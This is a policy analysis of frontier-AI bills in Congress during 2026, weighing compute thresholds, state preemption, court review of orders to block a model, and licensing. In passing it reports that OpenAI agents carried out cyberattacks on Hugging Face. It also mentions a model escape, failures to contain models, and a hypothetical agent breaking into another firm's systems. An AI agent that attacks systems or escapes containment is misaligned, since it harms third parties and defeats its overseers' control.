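The comparison with the FRONTIER Act is less one-sided for developers in the middle. That Act requires only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety plans. Anthropic's framework would have an evaluator examine every covered developer's models, give its own view of the risk, and publish any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. Assessing the risk is more useful than checking whether a developer followed its own plan, but nobody has checked whether the evaluator is fit to do it.

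#### Who can stop a model

The draft would make the Commerce Department present a detailed case to a judge, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model in use. A judge might well consider that harm anyway, but only the developer could cite the statute to support its arguments about harm.

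Cimino defended the role of the courts, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse. He said that Anthropic wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over workplace and chemical dangers, and that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that even for workplace hazards, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wants officials to take the model down first and argue afterwards.

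The two positions differ mainly on speed, and a statute could narrow that difference. Anthropic's June framework mentioned an option similar to the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders, in which emergency remedies would lapse unless a court upheld them within a set period. If the draft had included this option, it would have resolved much of this objection.

Anthropic's experience gives it a clear reason to want courts to check the Commerce Department's power. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch", and Mowshowitz cites the government's improvised action against Anthropic's Fable 5 as proof that officials can already take a model down. The same check would also protect a developer whose model really was dangerous.

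#### What states could still do

Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would displace the frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, while leaving child-safety laws in place. It would go further than that act by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin and Hashim think the draft could leave less power to stop a model than exists now, because it would end the state power and add a federal one that would be hard to use.

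In June, Anthropic argued that existing state rules should stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposals (Quartz, 2026). A draft with self-certified evaluators and no power to set standards doesn't clearly meet that condition. After the criticism, Cimino said the language on preemption was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He wanted to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down its models. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the planned revision on October 20.

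#### A different threshold

The safety side did complain about one number, the amount of harm that makes a risk catastrophic. Cimino said the draft copied its figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from California law, and he agreed that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. Mowshowitz thinks they were always too high and cites the Hugging Face incident as an example of the problem.

McCandlish used the same incident to argue for a lower compute threshold. Both points could be correct, but they call for different amendments. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would cover a developer whose largest training run used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. It would not help a regulator act on an escape that hurt nobody if the law still defined the danger by 50 deaths.

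The draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in places. Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security and with ways to handle failures to contain a model and the risks of automated AI research. The programming-tool company in the first table would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act, but under Anthropic's draft it would need a safety framework, a risk report every six months, an outside evaluator and regular attempts to break into its own systems. The technology giant would already have comparable duties under the FRONTIER Act, so the main changes for it would be that its evaluator would not be licensed and that the government would have to go to court.

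## How Congress has negotiated the threshold, from drafts to markup

Obernolte and Trahan published two versions of their proposal in the summer of 2026. In the second, they rewrote the company-size tests and took much less power from the states, but left the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. This is some evidence that their critics were asking for changes to the size tests and the state provisions, not to the threshold.

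### From the June draft to the July bill

In March, Sen. Marsha Blackburn released a draft of nearly 300 pages, the Trump America AI Act, which combined AI and internet proposals from both parties. She presented it as support for a December executive order in which President Trump called for lawsuits against states over their AI laws. According to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026), the bills in the package had generally not had a markup in this Congress.

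The Great American AI Act draft of June 4 would impose federal safety duties on the largest developers. In exchange, states would lose the power to pass laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, although they could still regulate how people use and deploy models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported that the audit and transparency requirements and the freeze on the broadest state powers would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

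The freeze covered far more developers than the duties did. Roll Call found that a document from Trahan's office listed California's AB 2013 among the laws the draft would displace. That law requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and it isn't limited to frontier models. The draft's duties applied only to developers above 10²⁶ operations with more than $50 million in revenue, so the draft would have freed small developers from AB 2013 without placing any federal duty on them.

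The same document described the frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) likewise concluded that the draft could preempt all three. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* took the opposite view of the draft's effect on state laws, but a document from a lead sponsor's office is better evidence of what the sponsors intended.

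Most of the recorded objections were about preemption. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the limits on states. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," Steinhauser said in a Roll Call story. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and would trade away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer-protection laws.

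Haworth's charge seems too broad, because the draft exempted laws on use and deployment, which include most consumer protection laws. But the line between developing a model and deploying it isn't sharp. For example, a state child-safety law might require companies to train their chatbots not to encourage self-harm, and companies would have to comply with it during development. Roll Call reports a real case in which the line is awkward: the draft would have displaced only part of SB 942, a California law on watermarking AI content.

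Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would displace so many state laws. Bullock wanted Congress to fix the draft rather than drop it. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers expected the draft to fail in committee or in the House because some companies and various members opposed it.

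The draft included the text of an older bipartisan bill, which DLA Piper identifies as the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. That text would establish CAISI in law, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The House Science Committee voted on the center separately in late June. A bill that only sets up a testing center doesn't need a compute threshold, because Congress doesn't have to define who is covered if it isn't compelling anyone. Leading developers already work with CAISI voluntarily.

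On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the parts of the draft concerning the Commerce Department as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors. A press release for one endorsement, carried by Capitol Releases, says they narrowed the preemption during seven weeks of feedback. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* says the bill would override new state laws on three subjects: outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. California could keep AB 2013. The sponsors also dropped the $50 million floor, added a third tier of duties, and moved oversight from CAISI to a new Under Secretary.

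The July bill's narrower preemption had no end date, however. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that the bill was "permanently tying the hands of states on AI laws". The June draft would restrict the states more for the first three years, but its freeze would then end unless Congress renewed it, leaving the July bill as the more restrictive of the two.

The July bill won support that the June draft lacked. Public Knowledge and Fathom both endorsed it. The bill would create the market of independent verifiers that Fathom wants, and Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said in a release on Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Some supporters still worried that the bill would displace state laws before the federal replacements were ready. This is a practical problem because the largest developers wouldn't need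 a verification organization until the government had built a licensing system.

### The push for a markup

Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the four cosponsors, pushed for a markup in September. As of September 9, LegiScan listed only two actions for the House bill, its introduction and its referral to committee, both on July 23. No committee had marked it up by then, so no member had voted on the 10²⁶ threshold or offered an amendment to change it.

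A markup later in the autumn seems unlikely, though the September record doesn't rule it out. By early December, Trahan had replaced the bill with a revised version and was still negotiating with Obernolte over it, which would be unusual if a committee had just approved the bill. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, so no committee could have marked it up, and Schiff didn't introduce the MONITOR Act until December 3.

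The Energy and Commerce Committee was the lead committee on the FRONTIER Act. The Science Committee could also consider the provisions in its jurisdiction, for as long as the Speaker allowed. Trahan sits on Energy and Commerce but belongs to the minority party, and a committee's chair decides which bills it marks up. Supporters therefore needed the majority's leaders to back the bill, whatever its compute threshold.

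On September 16, after OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, ten members wrote to House leaders. They called such incidents "warning shots", as quoted in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). They asked for action on bills that committees had already approved and on others that were ready for committees to consider. Obernolte, Jacobs, Beyer and Lieu all signed the letter, agreeing that some legislation needed to move, though they would soon back different bills.

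By Saxena's count, committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer. The letter referred to dozens, perhaps over a longer period. On the day of the letter, the House passed an AI-related bill on how data centers affect energy costs, but no frontier safety bill had reached the floor.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized a Reuters report on the senators' own draft, which included a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. As late as mid-September, negotiators still expected the bill to let the federal government block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. The draft competed with many others, as Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development*, counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers.

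### Three bills that leave state law alone

The revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and the MONITOR Act dropped that combination by leaving stronger state laws in force. Hashim and colleagues called this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

Trahan's revised bill is the mildest of the three. It relies on independent verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its change on preemption addresses the main objection to the June draft and ARI's complaint about the July bill, but Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. Preemption is the most likely reason for his absence, since both texts he did sponsor preempted state law, though neither member has said so on the record.

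The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would again do the verification. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing the Trump administration's current practice.

The SAFE AI Act would involve the government most deeply in the companies' work. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an agent broke into another firm's systems while doing a task, that firm could presumably sue the agent's developer.

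It was also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Rep. Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said in the November release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs that it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Republicans who care about state power have a reason to oppose preemption, so the issue doesn't divide the parties as neatly as the Obernolte–Trahan talks might suggest.

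The table compares these proposals with the June draft and the July bill. "Not established" marks terms still to be confirmed from the bill texts.

| Proposal | Compute threshold | Company-size test | Power to update the threshold | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June 4) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $50 million to be covered, above $500 million for the heavier duties | Not established | Blocks state rules on model development for three years |
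| FRONTIER Act (July 23) | More than 10²⁶ operations | None for the base tier; mainly AI development spending over 36 months for the two upper tiers | Under Secretary of Commerce can raise it but not lower it | Blocks state rules on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier AI, with no end date |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Not established | Not established | Not established | Stronger state laws stay in force |
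| SAFE AI Act draft | Not established | Not established | Jacobs calls the bill "built to adapt"; procedure not established | Federal minimum; states can go further |
| MONITOR Act (December 3) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Stronger state laws stay in force |

Hashim and colleagues compare the last three bills by their approach to licensing, testing, liability and timing, but don't mention a compute number for any of them. Since they are specialists who follow the subject every week, the omission is a small sign that they didn't think the number was what divided the bills.

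Unlike the earlier bills, the SAFE AI Act could also be used to limit compute. It would let CAISI require a company to set and follow limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", the most obvious of which is computing power. The government might use this power to cap the number of operations in the next training run of a company already covered by the law. The counting problems from earlier in the process would then matter much more. Whether synthetic data counts toward the total, for example, would affect how large a model the company could build as well as whether it had to file a report.

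### Developers below the federal line

A federal law that covers only developers above 10²⁶ operations but stops states from regulating the rest can leave a regulatory gap, as described in Section 1. The size of the gap depends on the wording of the preemption clause, which varies a lot among the 2026 proposals.

A state might decide that 10²⁶ is too high and require a safety report from anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. One hypothetical developer trained its largest model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and earns $1 billion a year. Another used 2 × 10²⁶ but has only $4 million in revenue. The table shows the duties each would have on this subject. The last column assumes a federal minimum with a threshold of 10²⁶ and no size test.

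| Developer | June draft | FRONTIER Act, if preemption covers only frontier developers | FRONTIER Act, if preemption covers all AI developers | Federal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ operations, $1 billion revenue | None | State duties | None | State duties |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $4 million revenue | None | Federal base duties | Federal base duties | Federal and state duties |

The June draft imposed no federal duties on the second developer, whose revenue was below the draft's floor, and it would also have preempted the basic reporting duties that such a developer has under California's SB 53. Changing the compute threshold could not have closed this gap.

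The July bill fixed that, but it is ambiguous about the first developer. The clause bars new state obligations on "AI developers" concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines "frontier developer" separately, so a court could plausibly infer that "AI developers" means a larger group. It could also plausibly reason that a model below 10²⁶ isn't frontier AI under the Act, so states remain free to regulate its developer.

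Nobody would lose much at first under either reading, because California, New York and Illinois also use 10²⁶. The difference would matter when somebody wanted to change the threshold. If the broad reading prevailed and California's Department of Technology recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, the legislature couldn't apply these kinds of duties to the newly covered developers. The federal Under Secretary couldn't lower the threshold either. Only Congress could, and it hasn't yet passed a frontier AI law.

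An increase in the federal threshold could widen the gap. If the Under Secretary raised it to 3 × 10²⁶, the second developer in the table would no longer have federal duties for its next model. States could regulate that model under the narrow reading, but under the broad one, no federal or state rules on these subjects would apply to it.

The June draft's three-year limit offered some protection here, but three years is a long time when the compute needed for a given ability may fall threefold each year.

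Congress could close the gap with one sentence limiting preemption to developers that have federal duties on the same subject. A credible objection is that a company above the threshold would then follow one national rule, while a smaller company below it might have to follow several different state laws. A start-up might reasonably prefer a light federal duty with protection from state laws to having neither. Lawmakers could make that arrangement optional, or impose a short federal reporting duty on developers between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ in exchange for preemption.

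A federal minimum makes it less important for Congress to get the threshold right, because if Congress sets it too high, states can cover the developers it missed. But companies may then face different thresholds in different states, and the state with the lowest one may in practice set the rule for everyone who sells there.

### The number beside the other disputes

Critics of the Obernolte–Trahan texts mostly sought changes to provisions other than the compute threshold. Steinhauser, Haworth and Bullock objected to the June draft's preemption. ARI objected to preemption in the July bill and to letting developers make the first decision about whether to release a dangerous model. David Sacks made the best-known objection to a specific threshold, 10²⁵, but he was criticizing Anthropic's draft, not a bill that any member had introduced.

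The sponsors' changes fit this pattern. They had seven weeks to learn what was keeping members from supporting the bill, and they rewrote preemption and the size tests but not the 10²⁶ threshold. If members had been withholding support because of the threshold, changing the exponent would have been the easiest concession.

Another explanation for the lack of argument is that a 10²⁶ threshold burdens hardly any companies. Very few publicly known models exceed it, and the three state laws already use it. Nearly every company is exempt and so has a reason to leave the threshold alone. The response to Anthropic's draft suggests that lowering it to 10²⁵ would bring in opponents who have so far had no reason to speak up, even if a size test would exempt most of them. The lack of argument therefore shows that 10²⁶ wasn't blocking these texts, but it doesn't show that Congress could have chosen any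 other number as easily.

The other disputes, most clearly the one over licensing, also affect how much the threshold matters. The July FRONTIER Act requires a small company that crosses the threshold to publish a report when it releases its model, whereas a licensing law would make it wait for approval before release. If approval took two months, a leading developer could lose half its head start on each new model, because open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. Under licensing, companies just above the threshold would fight much harder over where it was set, and a company with a modest model would have a good argument for raising it.

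A lower threshold would require more staff for government testing. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list includes two developers with models above 10²⁶ and a dozen with models above 10²⁵. If the SAFE AI Act required a team of 20 evaluators in each covered company, a figure invented for illustration, the higher threshold would require 40 people and the lower one 240. CAISI would also have to compete with the laboratories for qualified evaluators. These staffing needs are a reason to start with a high threshold or a strict size test, even for lawmakers who think models at 10²⁵ deserve attention.

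The exact threshold matters less for liability than for licensing. A company included by mistake would pay little beyond insurance if its model did no harm. But if the threshold left out a dangerous model, its victims couldn't use the new rule. Congress could therefore reasonably apply liability to far more developers than it requires to get a license, just as it could ask for a short report at a lower threshold than it uses for an audit. The published comparisons contain no sign that sponsors have discussed separate thresholds of this kind.

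Preemption still looks like the hardest of these disputes to settle. Removing it satisfied the safety groups' main complaint, but a company that wanted a single national rule would not get one from the revised FRONTIER Act. A compute threshold is easier to compromise on, because two members who want 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ can agree on 3 × 10²⁵, or on the lower number with lighter duties. There is less room for compromise on whether a federal law overrides California's, although the July bill's list of three subjects was a fair attempt at one.

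### What has to start again in January

If a bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it with a new number, new committee referrals and new signatures from cosponsors. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act about a month before that date, so he probably intended the text for the next Congress. Beyer said in November that the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still seeking comments on the wording and working with the committees that would handle the bill.

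Those committees will have different leaders. Hashim and colleagues expected Democrats to take control of Congress in January, which should make a markup easier to get for bills that Democrats lead. To become law, a bill would still need the president's signature and, in practice, some Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. The members who want a single national standard would therefore keep some bargaining power, and preemption could return in a final deal even though the December bills left it out.

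Without waiting for a statute, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If the companies comply, lawmakers will learn more about what such audits cost, which they did not know when they wrote the tiers of the FRONTIER Act.

Delay also makes it harder to keep the same threshold. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the next Congress passed the act at the end of 2027, those measures would start in mid-2029. By then, if efficiency triples each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations copied from the 2026 bills would be about sixteen times too high to cover a model with an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to achieve today.
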